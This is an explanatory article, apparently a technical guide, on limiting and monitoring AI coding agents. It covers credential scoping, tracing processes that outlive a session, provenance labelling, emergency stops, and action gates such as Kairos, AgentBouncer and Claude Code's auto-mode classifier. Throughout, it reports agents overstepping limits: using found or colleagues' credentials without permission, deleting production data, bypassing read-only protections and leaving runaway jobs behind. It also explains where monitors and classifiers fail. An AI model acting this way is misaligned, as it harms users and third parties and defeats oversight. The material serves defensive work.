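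A separate backup helps only with the kinds of loss it covers. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted a set of tables inside a database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. Railway replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the situations were very different, because its safeguard applied to the deletion of a whole volume.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the case with two earlier ones in which agents deleted production databases. In all three, the agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. In one of the earlier cases, the agent had also destroyed the automatic snapshots, and the customer recovered the data only because Amazon's support staff held another copy.

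### How often models use credentials they find

AI companies have reported similar behaviour from their own models. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card, which covers the model's safety tests, that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, recounts an example from the card in which the model found credentials in a hidden local cache and used them without permission. In another, the user asked the model only to keep a job alive, and it copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job.

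Anthropic monitored use of Claude Mythos Preview within the company. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, the model tried to get around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, most often when it lacked credentials or faced an outage. One session can contain hundreds of responses, so the rate per session can be much higher. If the rate per response were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were independent, a session of 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one attempt. The figure covers attempts to get around restrictions of every kind, not just credential misuse.

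Some of the credentials belonged to outsiders. SecurityWeek describes a security test that Anthropic accidentally left connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system, apparently taking it for part of the test, and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI notes that OpenAI's agents used credentials that other organisations had exposed publicly. An agent with open internet access can therefore find credentials that a search of the developer's machine would miss.

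Outside researchers have measured the behaviour more directly. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway. A second model then continued each one, playing both the user and the computer for up to three exchanges. The user asked the agent to upload code and propose it for inclusion in a project. The service rejected the agent's own credential, but a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file.

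Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in between one and six of its 100 sessions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro doing so in six. The order of the models is uncertain because there are so few cases. The 95% interval is about 3% to 12% for six cases and 0.2% to 5% for one. The rates also understate how often agents use a credential they find, since in some sessions the agent never came across it. In one DeepSeek session, the simulated user objected that the proposal now appeared under the colleague's name, and the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.

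Kaya and colleagues separated finding a key from using it. They gave small open models limited database access and left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Over 4,032 trials,

share that used it = share that saw it × share of those that used it

0.6% = 2.6% × 22.6%

The models saw the credential in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database denied a request. Qwen3.5-9B accounted for 20 of the 24. This analysis was not part of the original plan. In the one task designed to test for misuse, the agents did not find the credential in any of the 288 trials. They guessed at administrator logins in 127 of those trials, but none of the guesses worked.

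A narrower token can therefore prompt an agent to look for a broader one. Limiting the agent's own access works much better if the developer also removes the other keys it can find.

Telling the agent not to use the credentials is less dependable. PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent. In a separate test, Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two models completely stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. Lim and Neo did not test a similar rule for credentials.

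### Limiting the invoice agent's access

The invoice test needs no cloud access, so the safest option is to give the agent no token. If the developer agrees to let the agent use ten anonymised invoices from the cloud account, the developer can limit and trace that access in five steps.

1. Search everything the agent can read for secrets, including settings files, environment variables, command histories, saved logins, notes and database tables. For each one, check what the service actually lets it do, since Crane did not know that a token for domains could delete data. Here the search finds the cloud token in the settings file. The developer cancels it instead of just deleting the file, because copies may exist in logs or earlier prompts.

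2. Issue a new token limited by resource, action and time. If R is the set of permitted resources, A the set of permitted actions and T the expiry time, the service should accept a request to perform action a on resource r at time t only when

   r ∈ R, a ∈ A and t < T

   All three limits matter. Expiry after an hour would not have helped PocketOS if the agent had found the token in its first minute.

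3. Keep the new token out of the model's view. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes vaults that store tokens separately from the agent's code. The agent can send its request to a small program outside its environment, which adds the token and forwards the request. The agent then has no token to copy into a file or prompt. It can still misuse the connection, so the program should forward only requests for the ten invoices.

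4. Give the agent its own identity, so that the cloud service's log does not attribute its actions to the developer. Where an agent serves several people, it should also have no more access than the person it is working for:

   effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

Goel recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which carry the user's authority without exceeding it. They would stop the company agent from fetching a project that the employee cannot open.

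5. Review the token's use in the cloud service's own log. Refused requests deserve an alert, because agents in the database study usually turned to the planted credential after a refusal. The service should also report any use from an unexpected machine, which would suggest that someone has copied the token.

The replacement gives the agent far less reach than the token it found:

| | Token in the settings file | Replacement |
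|---|---|---|
| Resources | The whole cloud account | Ten anonymised invoices |
| Actions | Read, change and delete records, start deployments | Read |
| Expiry | None | One hour |
| Location | A file the agent can read | A vault outside its environment |
| Name in the service's log | The developer | The invoice agent, acting for the developer |

If the agent now opens the settings file, it finds no token. If it asks for the full customer table, the service refuses and records the attempt. The agent can still send the ten invoices elsewhere, so the developer had them anonymised first.

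### What narrower access costs

Cancelling an old token breaks anything else that depends on it. A nightly report may have used the same cloud token for years without anyone recording it. The developer can look for such uses in the service's log before cancelling the token, but a job that runs once a year may not appear there. Goel also points out that narrow tokens require extra infrastructure to manage and can interrupt legitimate work.

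Many tools are not ready for short-lived tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. The paper also cites a count of 24,008 secrets in tool-server settings files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked.

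Some services don't let developers set the limits they want. SQLite, a database stored in a single file, has no user accounts. In Cassandra, another database, a user with permission to modify rows can also empty a whole table. The developer can put a checking program in front of such a service, as in step 3, or give the agent a separate copy of the data.

An agent can still do damage under a well-chosen role. Kaya and colleagues compared the databases' default access with the limited roles that the database makers recommend. The limited roles eliminated the loss of original data on two systems, Valkey and Kafka, but barely changed it on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, between a third and a little over half of the loss came from deletions that agents made because of a hidden instruction in the data. The roles allowed deletions because ordinary work requires them.

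Permissions also tend to grow. Smith quotes the head of AppViewX, which sells credential management, as saying that people who build agents usually grant broad access at the start so that the agent won't stall later. Hardy saw the same pressure at Tymshare, where the rule for opening files grew to contain fourteen logical operators, and each new exception created security problems in programs that had been safe.

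Expiry dates counter this growth because permissions lapse unless someone renews them. The developer can also check a token's permissions against the service's log and remove those the agent hasn't used. Permissions needed only in rare emergencies, such as permission to restore a backup, will also look unused. It is safer to leave those with a person than to keep them in the agent's token.

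## Following processes and effects that outlast the session

Cancelling the cloud token ends the invoice agent's access to customer records, but the test database keeps running, the nightly test stays on the schedule, and the next session can still load the note. To account for effects like these, a monitor has to connect them to a session that may have ended hours or days earlier.

### How a process outlives its parent

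On Linux and macOS, a process usually starts another by copying itself. The copy, called the child, then loads a different program. In the invoice case, the harness starts a shell and the shell starts the database, so the three processes form a tree with the harness at its root.

A child process can keep running after its parent ends. If an agent starts a database from a shell and the shell exits first, the operating system gives the database a new parent, normally init, the first process to start when the machine boots. The process list then doesn't show that the database came from an agent.

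*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a May 2026 case in which four test processes started by an agent ran for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about a full processor core. They had become children of init, and the editor's terminal panel did not list them. The developer found them after a new computer became slow and its fans ran at full speed. A reply called this a known bug and suggested a setting that avoids it but also turns off the agent's sandbox.

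Stopping a task may not stop the processes it started. Li and colleagues saw an agent report a successful stop while the process kept running. The agent's task number referred only to a wrapper around that process. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor reports that the stop and cancel buttons did nothing.

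*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a more thorough method, used by the coding agent OpenDev. OpenDev signals every process in the command's process group to shut down, waits five seconds, and then kills any that are still running. However, a program can leave its process group. On Linux, a control group is harder to leave, because the kernel keeps new descendants in it even if their parent changes. Neither kind of group contains jobs that the computer's scheduler starts later.

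### Work that starts again later

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts and shell access for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two scripts that would run forever and replied "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running.

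In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The researcher had designed these requests to cause loops, so the tests do not show how often agents leave such jobs behind in normal use.

How long a scheduled job lasts depends on where it is stored. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes schedules that belong to one session. These stop when the session closes, and recurring ones expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. But resuming the session restores most unexpired schedules, and moving the session to the background lets its loops continue without a terminal. Anthropic also offers schedules that run on its own computers, even when the user's machine is off. A monitor on the user's machine cannot observe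 those runs.

Products also differ in what happens to sub-agents and background tasks. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), the processes of helper agents in Claude Code's agent teams end with the session, but their task list stays on disk. After the user resumes the session, the lead agent may try to message helpers that no longer exist. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant whose background tasks continue after the conversation ends. Cancelling one of these tasks does not undo what it has already written to outside services.

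An agent can resume work from saved notes even when no process is running. Li and colleagues found that text in an agent's memory file reappeared in the next session's prompt, and that a copy remained in the old session's transcript after the file was deleted. The agents in Shapira's study could edit their own operating instructions. They also had a checklist file that the harness prompted them to follow every 30 minutes by default, so adding one line to it had much the same effect as scheduling a job.

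### Why a process tree leaves out the nightly test

Suppose the invoice agent schedules the test at 4 pm and the test first runs at 2 am. The two events belong to different branches of the machine's process tree:

- 4 pm: init → terminal → harness → shell → program that edits the schedule
- 2 am: init → scheduler → shell → test

The branches meet only at init, which is an ancestor of every ordinary process on the machine. The test is therefore outside the tree that AgentSight follows, and it runs long after AgentSight's half-second window has closed. Adding the scheduler to the monitored tree would bring in every other scheduled job, including backups and software updates. A monitor could instead search for a process whose command matches the one the agent scheduled, but it would also find the same test when a colleague runs it by hand.

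The schedule file is the missing link between the agent's process, which wrote it, and the scheduler, which read it. A monitor can follow the agent's work from one process to the other if it marks the file at 4 pm and checks for the mark when another process opens it.

### How AgentLoupe carries a label through the gap

Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to do this. It attaches provenance labels, which are marks that record the agent interaction a process, file or connection came from. Small programs in the Linux kernel apply five rules:

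1. When the agent prompts the model, AgentLoupe recognises the prompt by keywords before encryption and gives the sending thread a new numbered label.
2. When a labelled process starts a child, the child gets the same label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the label against the file's inode, the file system's internal record of that file.
4. When another process opens or runs the file, that process gets the label.
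5. When a labelled process uses a network connection, AgentLoupe stores the label with the connection and passes it to the process that receives the data.

If the invoice agent's prompt gets label 41, the nightly test gets the same label as follows:

| Time | Event | Rule | What now has label 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 pm | The agent prompts the model, which responds with a command to schedule the test | 1 | The harness |
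| 4:00 pm | The harness starts a shell, which starts the program that edits the schedule | 2 | The shell and the editing program |
| 4:00 pm | The program saves the new schedule | 3 | The schedule file |
| 4:01 pm | The scheduler opens the changed file | 4 | The scheduler |
| 2:00 am | The scheduler starts a shell, which starts the test | 2 | The shell and the test |
| 2:00 am | The test connects to the database | 5 | The connection |

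A developer who finds the test running can look up label 41 and read the prompt that led to the test. The test database has the same label because it descends from the harness, and it keeps the label when init becomes its parent. The labels are stored in the local kernel, so they cannot follow data to a cloud service.

A later session that loads the agent's note gets label 41, which would merge two separate pieces of work. AgentLoupe therefore gives the session a new label, say 58, at its first prompt and records a link from 58 to 41. It also stops an older label from replacing a newer one and blocks transfers between sessions. It records blocked transfers as links, so the developer can still see that the first session may have influenced the second.

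Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent created a scheduled job that later opened a network connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the model interaction that had produced the job. In the other, one session saved an instruction in a file, a later session followed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. These cases show that the method can work, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates a false link or misses a real one.

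They did measure how much it slowed Claude Code, averaging five runs of each task:

| Task | Slowdown without passing labels on | Slowdown with all rules active |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure is presumably noise. Propagating labels added the most overhead to compilation, which makes many system calls and spends little time waiting for the model.

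### Earlier tools that recorded a whole system

Researchers tracked data through operating systems long before language-model agents existed. Whole-system provenance tools record how processes, files and network connections exchange information, so an investigator can trace a file back to everything that may have influenced it. In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) compared their tool, CamFlow, with two earlier ones, PASS and LPM, which some of them had helped to build.

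The older tools were hard to keep up to date. PASS, one of the first, changed 87 files of the Linux kernel, and its second version took more than two years to develop. Neither PASS nor LPM was ported to newer kernel releases. CamFlow relied on Linux's standard interface for security modules and changed only nine existing files, so its developers could adapt it to new releases within hours. It slowed a build of the Linux kernel by 2% and a simulated mail server by 11%.

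The amount of data was also a problem, because the record grows for as long as the machine runs. CamFlow lets users record only data that comes from a chosen file, program or connection, and it can follow that data from one process to the next. Pasquier and colleagues warn that a selective record is incomplete. For example, a record that follows only data leaving the customer table can help show where that data went, but not everything that influenced the invoice code.

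These tools could have linked the nightly test to the agent's process, but not to a particular prompt, because the prompt leaves the machine encrypted. As Bao and colleagues point out, the test would have been traced only to a single entry for the whole agent session. AgentLoupe adds the link to the model interaction, but as with the older tools, it is still difficult to decide how far a label should spread.

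### Labels that spread to everything

In the nightly-test example, the scheduler still has label 41 after it starts the test. If the scheduler starts a backup at 3 am, rule 2 gives the backup the same label, and rule 3 labels every file the backup writes. If the scheduler starts 20 jobs overnight and the agent created only one of them, 19 of the 20 links to the agent are false.

A long-running process takes in many inputs and produces many outputs, and a cautious monitor treats each input as a possible cause of every later output. *HADES* (2024), which describes a system for detecting attacks on company networks, calls this dependency explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end result for agents, in which every piece of data is labelled "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

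AgentLoupe's rule of starting a new label at each prompt limits the spread between agent sessions, but it does not help with the scheduler, which never prompts a model. Users can make labels expire or exclude programs that produce too many links, but either remedy can remove the link they need. A label that expires after eight hours would be gone before the test runs at 2 am, and excluding the scheduler would break the chain at 4:01 pm.

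A better remedy is to divide the long-running process into separate units of work. If the monitor treats each schedule entry as its own unit, the agent's entry passes its label to the test while the backup stays unlabelled. The monitor must be able to identify which entry started which job. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) recommended more detailed recording for the same reason, and concluded that algorithms working on coarse records could only reduce the problem.

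Labels that mark data as sensitive accumulate in much the same way. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that pass results to one another. Some tool calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. They measured the spread as

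L = (tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label) / (all tool calls)

A high L means a strict policy would block or delay many harmless calls. Most of the experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls. When four of those calls were sensitive and five agents were working, sending everything through a central coordinator raised L by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. The coordinator handles every agent's data, so it picks up the label and passes it on.

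Labels spread less when there were more agents, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But no arrangement prevented the spread, because nothing in the simulation could remove a label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a controlled way to remove labels. For example, the developer could review the nightly test and then clear label 41 from the scheduler itself. The simulation involved no language model, so its percentages do not predict how far labels would spread in a real system.

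### Labels that disappear

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that labels processes and files much as AgentLoupe does but does not record prompts. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. The monitor recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of computer and two ways of storing the labels. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. All the runs used the same prepared sequence, so they show that the rules work as designed but do not test the monitor on unfamiliar programs.

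One of Agent-Warden's storage methods attaches each file's label to the in-memory copy of its inode, so the label disappears if the machine restarts or the kernel discards that copy when memory runs short. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel tables, which a restart would normally clear. If the developer restarts the computer at 6 pm, label 41 is lost while the schedule file remains on disk, so the nightly test runs without a label. Cui and colleagues suggest storing labels on disk alongside the files, which would take more time and need more upkeep.

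A monitor also loses labels when data takes a route it does not observe. Agent-Warden records ordinary reads and writes but not memory-mapped files, which a program can change directly in memory. It does not follow data through pipes or sockets either, which processes commonly use to exchange data.

Agent-Warden can also spread labels too far. When a labelled child process ends, Agent-Warden labels its parent, even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues chose this rule so that a short-lived process could not break the chain of labels. But if the child already has a new parent, the label can go to a system process such as systemd, which starts many services on a Linux machine. Any service that process starts afterwards would inherit the label.

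Notes pose a different problem, because an agent may store them in a database and later repeat their content in other words. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast in one session and puts the figures in a report three days later. Labels that exist only while the agent runs would be lost by then. Their tool, NeuroTaint, saves the label with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note.

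NeuroTaint examines the logs after a run. It first compares the meaning of the source with the content of the later action. If they don't match, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action without the source. This can distinguish a note that influenced a session from one the agent merely loaded, which a file label cannot do.

On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier tool based on labels and known paths between tools, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint needs a full log of the agent's prompts, reasoning and tool calls, so it cannot analyse the nightly test if the test runs without an agent.

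### Closing a session

Since any labelling system can miss something, the developer should also check directly for whatever the agent has left behind. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal, notes that an agent may still have unfinished requests and working tokens when it stops. It recommends fixed clean-up rules and a final record of how the session closed. A developer can apply the same idea in seven steps:

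1. List the running processes, scheduled jobs, sub-agents, tokens and instruction files before the session, and make the same list afterwards. Include schedules and background tasks in cloud services. Anything new may have come from the agent, though on a shared machine some of it will belong to other people.
2. Give each new item that somebody needs an owner and an end date. The owner should be a person, since the agent's session is over. Remove everything else in the steps below.
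3. Remove unwanted schedules first, along with any program that restarts others when they stop. Otherwise they may bring back what the developer shuts down next.
4. Cancel sub-agents and unfinished requests. If a request cannot be cancelled, record what it may still do and how to repair the result.
5. Stop the remaining processes as a group, then check the operating system's process list. The agent's own task list is not enough, because it may omit processes that are still running.
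6. Cancel the session's tokens at the service that issued them, even if they will soon expire.
7. Read every new note and every changed instruction file, and delete what nobody has approved. Delete the old session's transcript too, or at least don't resume it, because it may contain a copy of a deleted note.

Suppose the developer has followed the earlier advice and given the invoice agent a one-hour token for ten anonymised invoices. The list might then look like this:

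| What remains | Where the developer finds it | Owner | End date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test database | Process list | None | None | Stop it and confirm that all its processes have ended |
| Nightly test | Scheduler | The developer | In two weeks | Keep it until then |
| One-hour token | Cloud service | None | None | Cancel it now |
| Note for later sessions | Notes file | The developer | When the billing work ends | Remove any customer details and keep the rest |

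An end date works only if something enforces it. Claude Code automatically applies a seven-day limit to recurring jobs within a session, but an ordinary system scheduler will run the nightly test until someone removes it. The developer can have the test's script check the date and exit if two weeks have passed, or schedule a second job that deletes the first.

Repeating the list the next morning and after the next restart is also useful, because a job that was waiting when the session closed may have started new processes by then, and some programs start only when the machine boots.

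## Deciding when to block, hold or stop an action

Cleaning up after a session comes too late for anything the agent has destroyed or sent. The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and the September clean-up script ran for 103 seconds. A log would not have prevented either loss, and even a fast emergency stop might not have saved much.

### What an emergency stop can still prevent

OpenAI can stop its own research jobs from a central system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how this works. A monitor sends the system the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes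 from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If the control system fails, the jobs get no output until it works again.

If a stop like this had covered the September agent, and someone had ordered it just as the script started, the script would still have deleted all 48,218 live files, because a running script needs no more output from the model. At an even pace, it would have deleted about 16,400 of them in the first 35 seconds.

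Somebody also has to notice a problem before ordering a stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that time. Automatic triggers can be faster. A training job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards document, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

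| Response | PocketOS: one request, nine seconds | September: one script, 103 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action in advance | Saves the database | Saves every live file, if the check covers each deletion |
| Hold the action until a check is complete | Saves the database, if the check rejects the request | Saves every live file, if the check rejects the deletions |
| Kill the process | Too late once the request has gone | Saves the files the script has not reached |
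| Stop the model's output | Too late, but prevents further requests | Does not stop the script, but prevents new commands |
| Restore a backup | Works if a recent, separate backup exists | Works if a recent, separate backup exists |

Stopping the model's output works best against harm that builds up over many steps, such as an agent trying one password after another, because each new attempt requires new output from the model.

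### Pauses that let other actions through

Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks, which include approval prompts, cancel commands and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, when the agent requested two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other took effect during the pause. For example, if the invoice agent requests a customer records download that needs approval and an email to a colleague that doesn't, both in the same step, the email can go out before the developer responds.

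Khan also found actions that took effect after the framework had confirmed a cancellation or reported a timeout. These tests used small scripted programs, so they show that this can happen but not how often. When real models ran in unmodified frameworks, an action took effect despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But on a benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

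Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every effect during a pause and rejects any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked all the violations Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate can guarantee this only if every effect has to pass through it.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Whether an action needs to be checked in advance depends largely on whether someone can repair the result. Steinder and Franke (2026) distinguish three classes of operation in *Towards an Agent Operating System* and point out that no existing operating system sorts operations this way.

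- **Reversible:** someone can restore the earlier state. If the agent overwrites a file, the developer can restore it from a snapshot.
- **Compensable:** a later action makes up for the effect without erasing it. If the agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund one charge, but the customer was still short of money in the meantime.
- **Irreversible:** nothing restores the earlier state. If the agent emails customer records to an outsider, the outsider can keep a copy.

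The same action can belong to different classes on different systems. For example, deleting a Railway volume through the API was irreversible until Railway extended its 48-hour delay to API deletions.

### Choosing a response

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* combines reversibility with stakes and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure would be. They are high if the agent handles sensitive data or can alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that freely combines tools or keeps memories between sessions can do more than one limited to predefined tools.

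The framework calls for stronger real-time controls when the stakes are higher, the action is harder to reverse or the agent has more reach, but it leaves the choice of response to the developer. One way to turn it into rules is as follows:

| Stakes | Effect | Agent with a few fixed tools | Agent with a shell, broad access or lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reversible | Allow and record | Allow and record |
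| Low | Compensable | Allow and record | Check automatically first |
| Low | Irreversible | Check automatically first | Check automatically, and ask a person if the result is unclear |
| High | Reversible | Apply to a copy and check automatically | Apply to a copy and have a person review it |
| High | Compensable | Check automatically first | Ask a person |
| High | Irreversible | Ask a person | Block, unless a person has approved this exact effect |

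These rules apply to effects that the authorisation boundary does not already forbid. The invoice agent has a shell, so its actions fall in the last column. If it creates a scratch file, the monitor only needs to record it. An edit to the billing code has high stakes but is reversible, so the agent should make it in a copy for the developer to review. The monitor should block the agent from downloading customer records, which would be irreversible because the agent may send them to the model's provider in its next prompt.

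Partnership on AI lists payments, messages and deletions as irreversible. This is a sensible default, but if a developer has tested a backup, they can treat deleting the files it covers as reversible.

### How Kairos delays a decision

Some actions are hard to judge when the agent first attempts them. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code project. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work, but this one tries to send the developer's private key to an attacker.

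Kairos lets the agent install the hook in a copy of the project and keep working. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the key, and Kairos refuses the request. Because this attempt is evidence against the hook, Kairos discards the hook before it reaches the real project.

The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and Kairos sits outside it. Files and network requests can leave only through Kairos, so a script's actions get the same checks as a tool call's. The treatment depends on what the agent is trying to do:

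| Effect | Treatment | When Kairos decides |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Apply it to a copy | Before merging the copy into the real folder |
| Sending a request that only needs a confirmation | Delay it and give the agent a stand-in reply | Before sending it |
| Fetching information the agent needs | Make the agent wait | Before sending the request |
| Doing something an explicit rule forbids, such as deleting the project's history | Refuse it | Immediately |

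Kairos does not delay every effect of the first two kinds. A written policy first sorts each effect e:

- refuse e if an explicit rule forbids it
- release e if every value in G(e) comes from a trusted source and ℓ(e) ≤ c(e)
- defer e otherwise

G(e) contains the values that control the effect, such as an email's recipient or the command to run. ℓ(e) is the sensitivity of the data the effect carries, and c(e) is the highest sensitivity allowed at its destination. The agent can send public data to a web address immediately if the user provided the address, but Kairos defers the web request if the agent found the address in an email.

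A person or a second language model then decides whether to allow each deferred effect. In the tests, a model made these decisions after receiving the user's task, the origin of each value and a record of the agent's actions. It could not override an explicit rule, and Kairos treated an unreadable answer as a refusal. The decision can wait only until an effect is about to become irreversible. The prototype also forces a decision when another effect needs to be held or the task ends.

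Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attempts to manipulate the agent through text it reads. The agent used GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls with rules a model derives from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, which turns the task into a fixed program | 0.2% | 38.0% |
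| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would have deferred | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |

The last two rows show that deferring roughly doubled the number of completed tasks without a measurable loss of security. The small advantage over the undefended agent may be noise, since each configuration ran only once.

Delaying actions disrupts open-ended tasks more. On a second benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but under attack the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Later steps often needed the real result of an action that Kairos was holding. When the attacker rewrote its text after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

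Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves without a decision, whatever the agent's motive, but the benchmarks tested it only against manipulation. They also used simulated tools, so an adapter replaced the virtual machine. Kairos would defer a request to a cloud service that only a stray settings file had mentioned. It might not catch an agent that does more than it should to something the user named, because the name comes from a trusted source.

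### How AgentBouncer judges system calls

AgentBouncer, a monitor for coding agents, decides whether to allow each system call before the kernel carries it out. In one test reported in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), a tool presented as a checker for code changes also secretly tried to delete a system file containing password data. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the check finish, and the agent completed its task.

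Most system calls are routine, so a list of 60 general permissions covers actions such as running standard system programs. AgentBouncer also reuses earlier decisions from the same run. Only the remaining calls go to a language model, along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model considers whether the call is necessary for the task and whether it is safe:

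- If the call is unsafe, it refuses, however necessary the call seems.
- If the call is safe and clearly necessary, it allows it.
- In between, the less necessary the call seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

For example, AgentBouncer lets an agent add a line to the shell's start-up file if the user asked it to change a setting stored there. It refuses the same edit if the user only asked the agent to update a project's documentation, because the edit is unnecessary for that task and could be malicious. It lets the agent write a scratch file in a temporary folder even if the purpose is unclear, because doing so is clearly safe.

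When AgentBouncer blocks a call, the program gets an ordinary permission error, which many programs can handle. For instance, a command that lists files may try to look up the owners' names and show their ID numbers instead if AgentBouncer blocks the lookup.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing an attack, giving 340 tests. AgentBouncer allowed the attack in 36 of them (10.59%). In runs without an attack, it refused at least one system call in 3.42% of legitimate tool calls, but only 0.25% of all legitimate tool calls failed as a result. The agent solved about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as without it.

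Most of the attacks that got through were steps that did not look clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a sensitive file. Unlike Kairos, AgentBouncer cannot delay its decision until it sees what such a step leads to. The model also could not see what a program was writing to a file, so 5 of 20 attempts to plant malicious code in the shell's start-up file got through.

Deciding before an action ran prevented harm that a faster reaction would not have prevented. Joos and Pradel also tested AgentSentinel, which examines events after they happen and kills the process responsible. In 24 attacks, the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and in 37 more, some damage occurred.

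The checks increased the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds. The language model made fewer than eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions per task. Without the model, AgentBouncer refused everything outside its general permissions and stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks, down from 72.94%.

### Letting a classifier approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic classifier, is already widely used. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

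File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

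Anthropic first published these error rates:

| | Blocked among 10,000 real tool calls | Missed among 52 real cases of overreach | Missed among 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full classifier | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The test included only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

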